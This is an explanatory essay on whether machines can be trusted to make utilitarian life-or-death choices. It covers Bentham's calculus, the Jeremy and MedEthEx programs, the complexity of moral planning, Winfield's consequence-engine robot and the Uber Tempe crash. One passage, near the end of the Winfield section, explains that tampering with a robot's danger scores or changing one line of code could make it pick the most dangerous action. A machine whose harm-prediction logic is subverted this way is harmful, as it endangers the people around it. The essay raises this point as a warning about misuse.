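# Can a utilitarian calculation be trusted with a machine's life-or-death choices?

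## What would the machine calculate?

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected, counting each person equally. On this view, making a moral choice involves adding up effects, and computers are good at addition. Some philosophers and engineers have therefore proposed that a machine facing a life-or-death choice should estimate how each available act would affect the people involved, add up the results and choose the act with the best total. For example, Majot and Yampolskiy suggest in *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus* that an eighteenth-century method for adding up pleasures and pains could serve as a working ethics for artificial agents.

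### The utilitarian sum

That method comes from the English jurist Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832). He took its core ideas from earlier writers, including David Hume and Cesare Beccaria, and organized those ideas into a system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) recounts, he declared in 1776 that the measure of right and wrong was the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He explained how to measure that happiness in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789.

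Bentham held that the value of a pleasure or pain depends on seven things: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, its chance of leading to more of the same (fecundity), its chance of not leading to the opposite (purity), and the number of people it reaches (extent). To judge an act, one values every immediate and later pleasure and pain it seems likely to bring one person, then subtracts the pains from the pleasures. One then does the same for everyone else and adds the results together.

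Bentham did not expect people to go through the full calculation "previously to every moral judgment", but he thought they should keep it in view and come as close to it as they could. He also had legislators in mind, who have months to weigh a law. In later terms, he treated the calculation more as a standard of rightness (what makes an act right) than as a decision procedure (the method an agent uses to choose). A machine that runs the calculation before it acts is using it as a decision procedure.

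*Introduction to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, divides utilitarianism into four elements. Consequentialism is the claim that we ought always to promote overall value. Welfarism is the claim that the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it. Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it, and aggregationism means that the total is what matters. Supporters of rival theories reject at least one of these. Some hold that an act can be wrong whatever its results, and others that we may favour our own families or should put the worst-off first.

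Nobody knows for certain what an act will do, so the sum has to handle chances. The usual device is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the products for one act. If an act *a* can lead to outcomes 1 to *n*, with probabilities *p* and values *u*, then

EU(*a*) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and the machine takes the act with the highest figure. *Types of Utilitarianism*, from the same textbook, separates expectational utilitarianism, which judges an act by its expected results, from objective utilitarianism, which judges it by the results it actually has. A machine has to choose before the results are in, so it can only work with expectations.

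Take a rescue drone that can reach one of two groups before a building comes down. One group has five people, each with a 30% chance of survival if the drone comes to them. The other has two people with a 90% chance each. Everyone the drone does not reach will die. Give each life saved the value 1, and the sums are short:

- go to the five: 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 expected survivors
- go to the two: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 expected survivors

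So the drone goes to the two. Many people will feel some pull toward the five, and the expected number of survivors does leave things out. If the chances are independent, going to the five carries a 17% risk that nobody survives, against 1% for the two. But it also carries a 16% chance of saving three or more people, which is impossible if the drone goes to the two. If instead the survival of all five depends on a single beam, there is a 30% chance that they all live and a 70% chance that none do. The expected number is 1.5 either way, so a machine that counts lives like this treats the two situations the same.

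### Most welfare, least suffering, fewest deaths

So far, the drone has kept expected deaths down to 5.2 out of seven instead of 5.5. That is not yet utilitarianism. People who want a machine to "minimise harm" can mean any of three things, and these can easily lead to different choices.

A utilitarian wants to maximize welfare, including survivors' future welfare. Suppose the five are children with about 70 years ahead of them and the two are in their eighties with about 8. If a year of life is worth the same to each of them, the expected gain is 1.5 × 70 = 105 years for the five and 1.8 × 8 = 14.4 years for the two. The drone should turn round, although this raises the expected number of deaths.

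The machine could instead aim for the least suffering. As a complete moral theory, this is called negative utilitarianism, which the teaching site A Level Philosophy and Religion contrasts with the ordinary hedonic kind, whose aim is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If we ignore the ages in the original case and assume that the two are unconscious while the five are awake and in pain, a least-suffering rule sends the drone to the five, because rescuing the two prevents no pain. But since dead people do not suffer, a machine that counts the surgery and years of disability survivors may face, and does not count their good years, can favour leaving people to a quick death. Anyone who asks for the least suffering in an emergency probably wants a rule that counts death itself as a loss.

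Minimising deaths is the easiest of the three to compute and the crudest. It ignores age, injury and pain, and it would let a machine paralyse ten people to save one life.

### Jeremy, a program that does the sum

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen turned Bentham's arithmetic into software and called it Jeremy. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project site, dates it to a 2004 workshop. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that Jeremy implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure and judges each act on its own.

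The user types in a description of an act and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five grades for that person, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three likelihoods: very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for every person and every act. Jeremy converts the grades to 2, 1, 0, –1 and –2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each act, and displays the act with the highest total, or every act that ties for it.

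Jeremy uses three of Bentham's seven circumstances: intensity, certainty and extent. It has no entry for duration, although Anderson and Anderson (2011) later wrote in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* that the theory would probably need a scale for it. Adding one is simple, since each person's contribution becomes intensity × duration × probability. The omission matters because a minute of severe pain and ten years of it both score –2. That is the lowest possible score, even for a death.

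A human supplies every one of these estimates, and the choice of label can change whom Jeremy recommends saving even when the arithmetic is correct. In the drone case, if the user enters each rescue as "very pleasurable", the two people who are "very likely" to survive score 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 3.2. The other five each have a 30% chance, which matches none of the labels. If the user calls that "not very likely", the five score 5 × 2 × 0.2 = 2.0 and Jeremy recommends saving the two. If the user calls it "somewhat likely", the five score 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5.0 and Jeremy recommends saving the five.

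The designers never claimed that Jeremy could find out such things for itself. Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program, given the same data a human would need, might follow the theory better than people do because it would do the arithmetic strictly where people only estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute omits the condition about data and calls a machine's computation of utility more reliable than human moral arithmetic could ever be.

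The narrower claim is more defensible. Strict arithmetic is an advantage, but a small one when the sum has only two terms. Jeremy adds the numbers impartially, but the user who enters them may be biased. If she rates her own inconvenience at –2 and the same inconvenience to a stranger at –1, the total will be biased in her favor. Jeremy also compares only the actions someone has typed in, not every possible action. A machine that could list its own options would do better, but it would need to know a lot about the world.

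### Why its makers moved on

Anderson and colleagues wanted an ethical theory that was consistent, had an answer for every dilemma, was possible for people to follow, and agreed with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet the first three requirements, but that most ethicists would say it fails the fourth, because it permits killing one person to save five if that produces more pleasure, net of pain. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson also object that the theory neglects justice, because what people deserve depends on what they have done and the calculation includes only future consequences.

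The Andersons turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one in a particular case. Ross left people to judge by intuition which duty is stronger. A machine needs a more definite method, and adding up the duties is not enough, as one of the Andersons' medical examples shows. A patient who understands what he is refusing turns down, on religious grounds, an antibiotic that would probably prevent some fairly mild complications. The doctor must decide whether to accept this or try again to persuade him. The Andersons score each option from –2 to +2 on three duties.

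| | Respect for autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | –1 | –1 | 0 |
| Try again | –1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

With equal weights, the total favors pressing the patient to reconsider. But the Andersons report that medical ethicists say the doctor should accept his decision. Anderson and colleagues reach the same verdict even for a patient who will probably die without the drug.

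So MedEthEx, the program they built for medical dilemmas of this kind, looks for a rule that fits the ethicists' verdicts instead of adding up scores. The scoring scheme allows 18 possible cases of this dilemma, and the program used the right answers to four of them to derive a rule that settled the other 14. The rule is to challenge the patient if his decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either fail to prevent some harm or deprive him of a great deal of benefit. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe putting a similar rule into a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A physician still tells the robot how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The rule is sensible, but it has only been shown to agree with ethicists, on one kind of dilemma with two options.

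*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons, rejects their retreat from utilitarianism and defends a machine with the single duty of bringing about enough expected welfare, though not necessarily the most. It grants that such a machine should start out following Ross's duties, since they work well when time and information are short, but it expects better information to reveal their limits. It also argues that a machine with several duties has to put numbers on values just as a utilitarian one does, which is hard to dispute given the numbers in the table above. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* is more radical. The Andersons drop the theory because it offends intuition, but this essay argues that writing ethics formally enough for a machine forces us to discard many of our intuitions. They disagree about which to give up when a clear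 theory conflicts with a firm moral judgement, and building more programs will not settle that.

Anderson and Anderson would not let a machine decide on its own where ethicists disagree about the right answer. This limit would rule out many life-or-death choices, quite possibly including the drone's.

### Sums that are not moral calculations

Many machines already add up weighted numbers before doing something dangerous, but few of them resemble Jeremy. The planning software in a self-driving car typically scores many candidate paths and takes the one with the best score. The terms in its formula stand for things like clearance from obstacles, hard braking and position in the lane, and engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well. Although the formula looks utilitarian, it need not include any term for how a person fares. It can certainly affect who gets hurt, but one can only find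 a moral theory in it by working backwards from the car's behaviour.

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text, and usually from people's ratings of its answers. When someone asks it which group the drone should save, it can give a verdict without adding up outcomes. It may write out a calculation, even a correct one, but those steps may not be how it reached the verdict. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) records Michael Anderson's doubt that anyone could ever guarantee ethical behaviour from deep-learning systems, which he describes as black boxes built from unvetted data. He said this before today's chatbots existed, and developers now do much more filtering and testing. Still, one can trace a bad answer from Jeremy to the entry that produced it, which one cannot do with a language model.

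### Five questions about trust

An explicit moral calculation specifies the people affected, the possible outcomes, their probabilities and the weights, and a critic can attack each part separately. A machine may handle one part well and another badly, so it helps to ask about each of the four.

1. Can the machine finish the sum? Two groups take two multiplications. A drone that must visit twenty sites has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders to choose from, and the building will not wait.
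2. Are its predictions good? The figure of 1.5 survivors rests entirely on the 30%. If the true chance is above 36%, the drone should have gone to the five.
3. Are its weights defensible? A weight is the number that a calculation assigns to a death, an injury, a year of life or a degree of pain. Counting lives can send the drone one way and counting years the other, and no amount of arithmetic says which to count.
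4. Is its answer right? Suppose the drone could save all five for certain by tipping a slab onto a sixth person who is in no danger. The total favours it. Many people believe in a constraint here, a limit on what one may do to a person even when breaking it would give a better total.

The fifth question is whether a human would do better. If the machine does not decide, a driver, doctor, commander or supervisor will. That person has to guess at the same 30%, perhaps while tired or frightened, or with a friend in one of the groups. A machine with mediocre predictions and debatable weights could still make better decisions than that person. It could also make worse ones, since the person may know something that nobody thought to give the machine.

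## Can a machine finish the calculation in time?

The rescue drone needs two multiplications to choose between two groups. Real emergencies offer more options, and a machine can take several in sequence, with a later action completing or undoing an earlier one. Even a short list of options can produce more sequences than any computer can evaluate.

Computer scientists study this problem in the field of computational complexity. They measure how the number of steps a computer needs to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial, meaning a fixed power of *n* such as *n*² or *n*³. It is intractable if the number grows faster, as 2ⁿ does, where every extra item doubles the work. This distinction is only a rough guide to what a computer can do in practice. A problem that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable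 although no machine could finish it for any interesting *n*, and a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps needs only 32 when *n* is 5.

### Counting the plans

The philosopher Stenseke (2023) applies this theory to moral decisions in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. He first supposes that a consequentialist machine has an oracle that reports in a single step how good the outcome of any act would be. With this oracle, which no real machine has, the machine only has to compare the outcomes.

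Choosing one act is easy. The machine queries the oracle once for each of the *n* acts and keeps the best one. If an outcome's total value is the sum of several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the machine makes one query per value per act, which is still quick.

The calculation gets harder when the machine can do several things, because the value of one act can depend on which others it takes. The machine can't simply score each act separately and take every one with a positive value. Suppose a fire has trapped people in a basement, and a robot can turn on the sprinklers, cut the power, or do both. Cutting the power alone does nothing about the fire. Turning on the sprinklers alone puts the fire out but electrocutes everyone. Cutting the power and then turning on the sprinklers saves them. A robot that scored the two acts separately would never turn on the sprinklers, so it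 would miss this solution.

So the machine has to evaluate sets of acts and the order of the acts within them. If a plan may contain at most two of the *n* available acts, the number of plans to evaluate grows roughly with *n*², which is manageable. If a plan may contain any number of acts, there are 2ⁿ – 1 possible sets, because each act is either in or out and the empty set does not count. If order also matters, the number of plans grows even faster, factorially.

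| Acts available | Sets of acts | Ordered plans | Time at 60 plans a second | Time at 1 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | 1 second | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | 46 hours | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 32,767 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 1,900 years | 41 days |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 billion years | 210,000 years |

A research robot in 2014 could simulate sixty of its possible next moves a second. At a million a second, a machine could work through ten acts in ten seconds. That might be fast enough for a drone if the building will stand for another minute, but it is useless for a car about to crash. Faster hardware helps little, since a computer a thousand times faster could handle only twelve acts in the same ten seconds.

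These figures assume that the machine examines every plan, which is sometimes unnecessary. The drone with twenty sites to visit has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible routes. But if only total flying time matters, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the shortest route in about 420 million steps, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. It works because the best way to finish the trip depends only on where the drone is and which sites remain. The method fails when a plan's value can depend on its whole sequence of actions in arbitrary ways, as Stenseke allows.

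### Taking away the oracle

A real machine has to predict outcomes for itself. Its predictions can take a very long time to compute, whether or not they are accurate.

A common tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running to each variable from those that directly influence it. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, with eight yes-or-no variables: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, whether at least two operators are at work, whether they are stressed, whether a trolley runs away, whether someone pulls the lever, whether the trolley heads for five people, and whether it heads for one. These variables have 256 combinations, but 22 probabilities are enough to describe them all because each variable depends directly on only a few others.

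To find the chance that the trolley heads for the five, the machine has to sum over the possible values of everything it does not know. If each variable depends only on the one before, the work grows in proportion to the number of variables, but it can grow exponentially when the dependencies are more complicated. Exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

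Calculating even a rough probability is NP-hard in general. Engineers can get round this by restricting the network. One known method gives good approximations in polynomial time if the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values close to zero. Stenseke points out that nothing guarantees that real-world problems will meet such a restriction. Ruling out probabilities close to zero is especially awkward for a machine that makes life-or-death choices, since fatal accidents often have such probabilities.

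The machine may also lack information it needs. A drone in smoke may not know which room the people are in, and taking a few seconds to look could be worth it. Planners model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine keeps a probability for each state the world might be in, updates those probabilities after every observation, and chooses acts partly for the information they bring. With four acts and two possible sensor readings after each, every step multiplies the number of possible futures by eight, giving 32,768 after five steps and about 10¹⁸ after twenty.

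Finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Researchers believe that PSPACE contains problems harder than any in NP. If the number of steps has no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

### What a worst-case result is worth

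Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This standard is demanding because he mostly analyses exact solutions, in which the machine must be guaranteed to find the best option, and he asks how the computation required grows in the worst case among all the inputs the problem allows.

These proofs concern what happens as problems get larger and more interconnected, so they tell us little about a particular machine with few options. A drone with four possible acts has 64 ordered plans, and it can check them all in a fraction of a second if predicting each outcome takes little computation. A medical device with twenty loosely connected variables can calculate its probabilities almost instantly. Many real problems stay small or have a structure that a good programmer can exploit.

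The proofs do mean that no manufacturer can truthfully promise that its software will find the best plan before the deadline in every situation, and faster chips will not change that. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a machine has to ask how many options it compares, how far ahead it looks, and what happens when it meets a larger problem than its designers expected.

An engineer can get an exact answer quickly by cutting the list to four acts, but the cut may remove the one that would have saved everyone. If the four that remain are all bad, the best of them can easily be worse than an approximate choice from a list of forty.

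A utilitarian philosopher can accept all of this, because the theory may still be correct as a standard of rightness even if nobody can compute what it requires. Stenseke suggests that consequentialism may work better as an ideal than as a practical strategy, but he then asks what use a moral theory is if it cannot inform decisions. Bentham recommended keeping the full calculation in view and coming as close to it as possible. That is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it does little to justify a machine whose appeal was that it would actually do the calculation.

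### Are rules any quicker?

If computing consequences takes too long, perhaps the machine should follow rules instead. Many researchers in machine ethics assume that following rules takes less computation. One formal analysis seems to prove this, but another seems to disprove it.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, the computer scientists Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel ask how hard it is to check whether a finished plan is morally permissible. They give the machine a list of acts, a list of facts about the world, and a number for how good or bad each act and each fact is. In their version of the footbridge trolley case, a trolley will kill five people unless the machine pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. They give pushing a value of –1. The deontological principle requires every act in a plan to be good or neutral in itself, so a machine that follows it looks up that number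 and rejects the plan to push the man.

The utilitarian machine ignores the value of the act and adds up the values of the facts at the end. If it pushes, the five live (+5) and the man dies (–1), for a total of 4. If it does nothing, the five die (–5) and the man lives (+1), for a total of –4, so it pushes. This takes only two short sums because the case has two possible endings. In general, the machine must check that no reachable ending is better than the one it chooses, and a world with thirty yes-or-no facts can have over a billion endings.

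Lindner and colleagues work out the difficulty for several other principles as well.

| Principle | What the machine has to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | the value given to each act in the plan | one look per act |
| Do no harm | whether leaving out some of the acts would have avoided a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | mainly, whether a harm serves as a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
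| Asimov's first law | whether any other plan would have avoided a harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | whether any other plan leads to a better ending | PSPACE-complete |

A co-NP-complete check requires the machine to show that no counterexample exists, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this in every case. To run the do-no-harm check on a plan of ten acts, the machine may have to consider all 1,023 ways of leaving out one or more acts.

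Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defines a "satisfaction condition" each for hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analyses how long a machine would take to meet it. Hedonism's condition is the easiest to meet, and the other two fall into equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in Reynolds's worst case, and they describe his result as conflicting with that of Lindner and colleagues.

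I would be a contradiction only if both analyses meant the same thing by deontology.

Lindner and colleagues give the machine acts that already have moral values assigned, so all the hard moral thinking is done before the calculation begins. Reynolds instead measures how long a machine needs to satisfy a condition drawn from the theory. The table above shows how much the answer depends on this choice. Although Asimov's law is worded like a rule, checking it is as hard as checking for the greatest utility, because it mentions harm that another plan could have prevented. A principle takes more computation when the machine must compare more alternatives, whichever school of ethics the principle comes from.

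A rule-following machine can check a given plan quickly, but finding a plan is a separate task. In the formalism that Lindner and colleagues use, deciding whether any plan reaches a given goal is already PSPACE-complete. A rule-following machine that has to find its own way to rescue someone therefore faces the same worst case as the utilitarian one.

Stenseke adds two conditions for fast rule-following. The machine must recognize that it is in a situation the rule covers, and the prescribed act must be appropriate in every such situation. Someone has to do a lot of work beforehand to meet both conditions.

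### A robot that simulates its next move

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe the research robot that managed sixty simulations a second in *Towards an ethical robot*. They built a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the result of each of the robot's possible next actions, including the effect on others nearby. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and influences which action the controller selects. As an article on the robotics site Robohub explains, it identifies actions the robot should not take.

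Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person walking towards a hole. The engine scores the danger of each action from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for the person.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her, which is mildly dangerous for both but keeps her out of the hole. This least-harm rule puts people before robots, but it is far from a full utilitarian calculation. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a philosopher accepts that the robot can attend to "one kind of moral consideration" but does not claim that it can choose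 the right action all things considered.

The real experiment used small wheeled robots, with one or two of them standing in for people, and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second cycle. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. The team therefore laid a grid of 30 points the robot could move to over the area around the hole and the robot's goal. In place of the simple table, they used a formula that favoured points near the goal and, when someone was in danger, points near that person. This was still too much for the robot's own processor, so the simulation ran on a laptop connected to it over Wi-Fi.

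With one proxy human, the robot succeeded in every run. It left its path, headed off the other robot, and then went on to its goal. Other machines may not do as well. *Ethical robotics*, a report from BCS, the British computing society, describes a repeat of the experiment with two humanoid robots in which the rescue worked only about half the time.

The team then added a second proxy human, and both proxies headed for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. The robot saved one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. There was clearly time to save one, but the robot would start towards one proxy, detect the danger to the other, and turn. Winfield calls this dithering. It could happen because the engine began afresh every half second, so the robot could reverse its decision each time.

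The machine saved 22 of the 66 proxies in total. It would have saved at least 33 if it had picked one at random each time, stuck to that choice, and been as reliable as in the earlier trial.

The robot finished every calculation on time, but it scored only single moves. A machine that compared whole plans, such as "save the left one, then try for the right one", could have calculated that half-completing both rescues would save neither. But with 30 moves there are 900 ordered plans of one or two moves, and evaluating them at 60 a second takes 15 seconds. In the failed run that the paper illustrates, the robot had missed its chance after about 10 seconds. So the dithering seems to result from the same simplification that made the problem small enough to solve.

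### Deciding sooner

The obvious way to stop the dithering is to make the robot stay with its first choice unless another option becomes better by some margin, say two points on the danger scale. A commenter on Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov had imagined this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing two equal misfortunes picks one at random and then sticks to it. But a robot that does this reacts more slowly to new information. If the first proxy swerves away from the hole by itself, a robot with a large margin may keep chasing it while the second one falls in. A smaller margin reduces that risk but brings back some of the dithering.

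Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-breaking rule. Winfield explains that they wanted to test a balanced dilemma, and that ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule. That is a fair division of labour for a laboratory, but a robot working among people needs some rule. Leaving it out is also a decision, and in this experiment it led to worse outcomes than any sensible tie-breaking rule would have.

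Another way to save time is to stop at the first option that is good enough. Stenseke and Balkenius compared this with a full search in a simulated world of ten situations, where each act had a random value between –40 and +40. Over 300 decisions, accepting any act above a threshold was much faster than searching for the best one, but the results were only satisfactory. In the drone's case, a threshold of 1.5 expected survivors would send it to the five if it evaluated them first, even though going to the two offers 1.8. The threshold is itself a moral choice, since someone must decide how many avoidable deaths are acceptable in return for speed. This is less of a problem for those who require a machine to produce only enough expected welfare than for those who require the most.

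Approximation algorithms are a more rigorous version of the same idea, because they come with a proof of how far the answer can fall short of the best. But a guarantee of at least half the best result could mean saving 50 people when it was possible to save 100. Some problems do not allow even that guarantee. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get up to mischief. Medics face much the same problem when casualties outnumber them and get worse while waiting. Finding the best schedule for problems of this general type is PSPACE-hard, and so is determining whether the best schedule would achieve anything.

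A machine can also use an algorithm that someone can stop at any time. The algorithm finds a plan immediately, keeps looking for better ones, and returns the best so far when time runs out. Finding a good plan usually takes much less computation than finding the best one. For example, a machine that tests 60 plans a second can test 300 in five seconds, or 0.003% of the 9,864,100 ordered plans for the ten acts. If it draws those 300 at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one ranks among the top 1% of all plans.

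A high-ranking sequence may still have a bad outcome. If one rare sequence saves everybody and all the others save nobody, knowing that a sequence is in the top 1% doesn't help, and the machine cannot detect such a case. The answer also depends on how long the machine ran, which makes it harder for an investigator to reconstruct a decision afterwards. Somebody must also decide when the search should stop. If every second of delay reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.05, an improvement from 1.5 to 1.8 justifies at most six seconds of searching, but the machine cannot determine beforehand whether such an improvement exists.

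Finally, designers can have the machine do the calculation in advance. Stenseke and Balkenius tested a third program, which searched for the best act in each situation once, stored it as a rule and reused it. It did as well as the full search with one-twentieth of the computation. This is probably the most promising fix for emergencies, and hospitals and fire services already work in a similar way, using protocols written in advance. The experiment somewhat overstates how well the program would work in practice, because the same ten situations kept recurring and the program learned by trying out acts, which nobody could permit with real lives at stake. The program could learn in a simulator instead, but a stored rule doesn't help in a situation its designers did not foresee, and it may do harm in one that only looks familiar.

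### Winfield's second thoughts

Winfield (2025) no longer recommends building such robots. His talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* still presents the 2014 experiment as, to his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. He adds that no ethical robots are in real-world use, and that this seems unlikely to change for some years.

Winfield once thought that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He changed his mind because of the risk of misuse, not because of dithering, and gave his reasons around 2018 in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. A robot needs the same machinery to behave unethically as to behave ethically, because in both cases it must predict what will happen to people. The 2014 design picks the action least dangerous to the person beside the robot, and changing a single line of code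 would make it pick the most dangerous. Winfield came to believe that unscrupulous people might well compromise a robot's ethics, even under strong ethical governance, and that this raised very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

Part of this objection applies to any machine that can predict harm. A car that only avoids collisions also forecasts where pedestrians will be, and an attacker could misuse that forecast. But an ethical rule in a consequence engine also permits the robot to do things that an ordinary safety system would forbid, such as colliding with someone on purpose, and anyone who can tamper with the danger scores can exploit that permission.

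## Can a machine foresee what its choice will do?

Winfield's robot had little to foresee. It worked in a small arena that its designers had laid out, and the robots standing in for people just headed for the hole. A rescue drone above a collapsed building has more to foresee. It may finish its calculation in a microsecond and still fly to the wrong people, because most of the numbers in the calculation are predictions that could be wrong.

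The drone's choice between its two groups can depend on one estimate. It flies to the two people because it gives each of the other five a 30% chance, but it would fly to the five if that figure were above 36%. If the estimate is more than six percentage points too low, the drone goes to the wrong group.

Such a small error changes who lives but hardly changes how many. If the true chance is 38%, flying to the two saves 0.1 fewer lives on average, and if it is 60%, 1.2 fewer. So a utilitarian can be fairly relaxed about near-ties but should worry about large errors.

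The drone's calculation can go wrong in four ways. The drone may be wrong about what is there now, for instance if its heat sensor registers five people where there are three people and two radiators. Better sensors would help it count people. It may also be wrong about what others will do next, such as whether the people inside will crawl towards the noise. It may misjudge the effects of its own actions, such as whether the draught from its rotors will bring down loose masonry. Finally, it can predict almost nothing about what will happen much later to the survivors and the people whose lives they affect, because no sensor can detect those distant effects.

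### What a 30% chance means

If a machine gives someone a 30% chance of survival and that person lives, the outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was right. Judging its estimates requires many cases. A machine is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

Checking whether the drone's estimates are accurate takes many emergencies. Suppose it has reached 20 people on separate occasions after giving each a 30% chance of survival. On average, six should survive. But even if the drone were perfectly calibrated, there could easily be as few as two survivors or as many as ten, and ten is the number expected if the true chance were 50%. To measure the survival rate to within six points, enough to tell 30% from 36%, engineers would need about 220 such cases. Five people under the same beam don't count as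 five cases, because they may well live or die together.

The drone also learns only about the people it reaches. If it underestimates the chances of people trapped in basements, it will seldom fly to basements and so will seldom collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

Good calibration does not guarantee good choices either. Suppose half of all groups like the five have a 10% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. A machine that gives every group 30% is perfectly calibrated, and it flies to the two every time. A better-informed machine would go to the five whenever their chance was 50%, saving an expected 2.5 people instead of 1.8.

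A machine that is well calibrated in one set of conditions may not be in another. A drone that has learned survival rates from collapsed brick houses will still produce a figure for a concrete tower, and the figure will look just as precise. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) makes a similar point about driverless cars. In the usual trolley problem, the chooser knows exactly what each option will do, whereas a car has incomplete information, acts on probabilities, and makes a long sequence of decisions, each affecting the next. Roff argues that a car that learns needs a rich history of similar situations to do this well, and that nothing guarantees how it will behave in a completely new one.

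Engineers can't easily give a machine extensive experience of disasters. Roff describes researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who taught a small drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times, which nobody can do with people in the way. Engineers can simulate emergencies instead, but then the machine's predictions are only as good as the simulator's model of how buildings fall and how frightened people move.

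### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began to cross the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle. The car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

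The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian. Most of the later classifications came from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle | no prediction; not in the car's path |
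| 5.2 | "other", an unknown object | nowhere |
| 4.2 | a vehicle | nowhere |
| 3.9 | a vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | a vehicle and "other" by turns | along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | a bicycle | nowhere |
| 2.5 | a bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "other" | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | a bicycle | into the car's path |

Herzberg walked steadily across the road, but the software could not predict her path because it kept changing how it classified her. To predict a path, it combined an object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class, so it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated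 them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

Even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted where she was going. Its designers had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still have predicted her path from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

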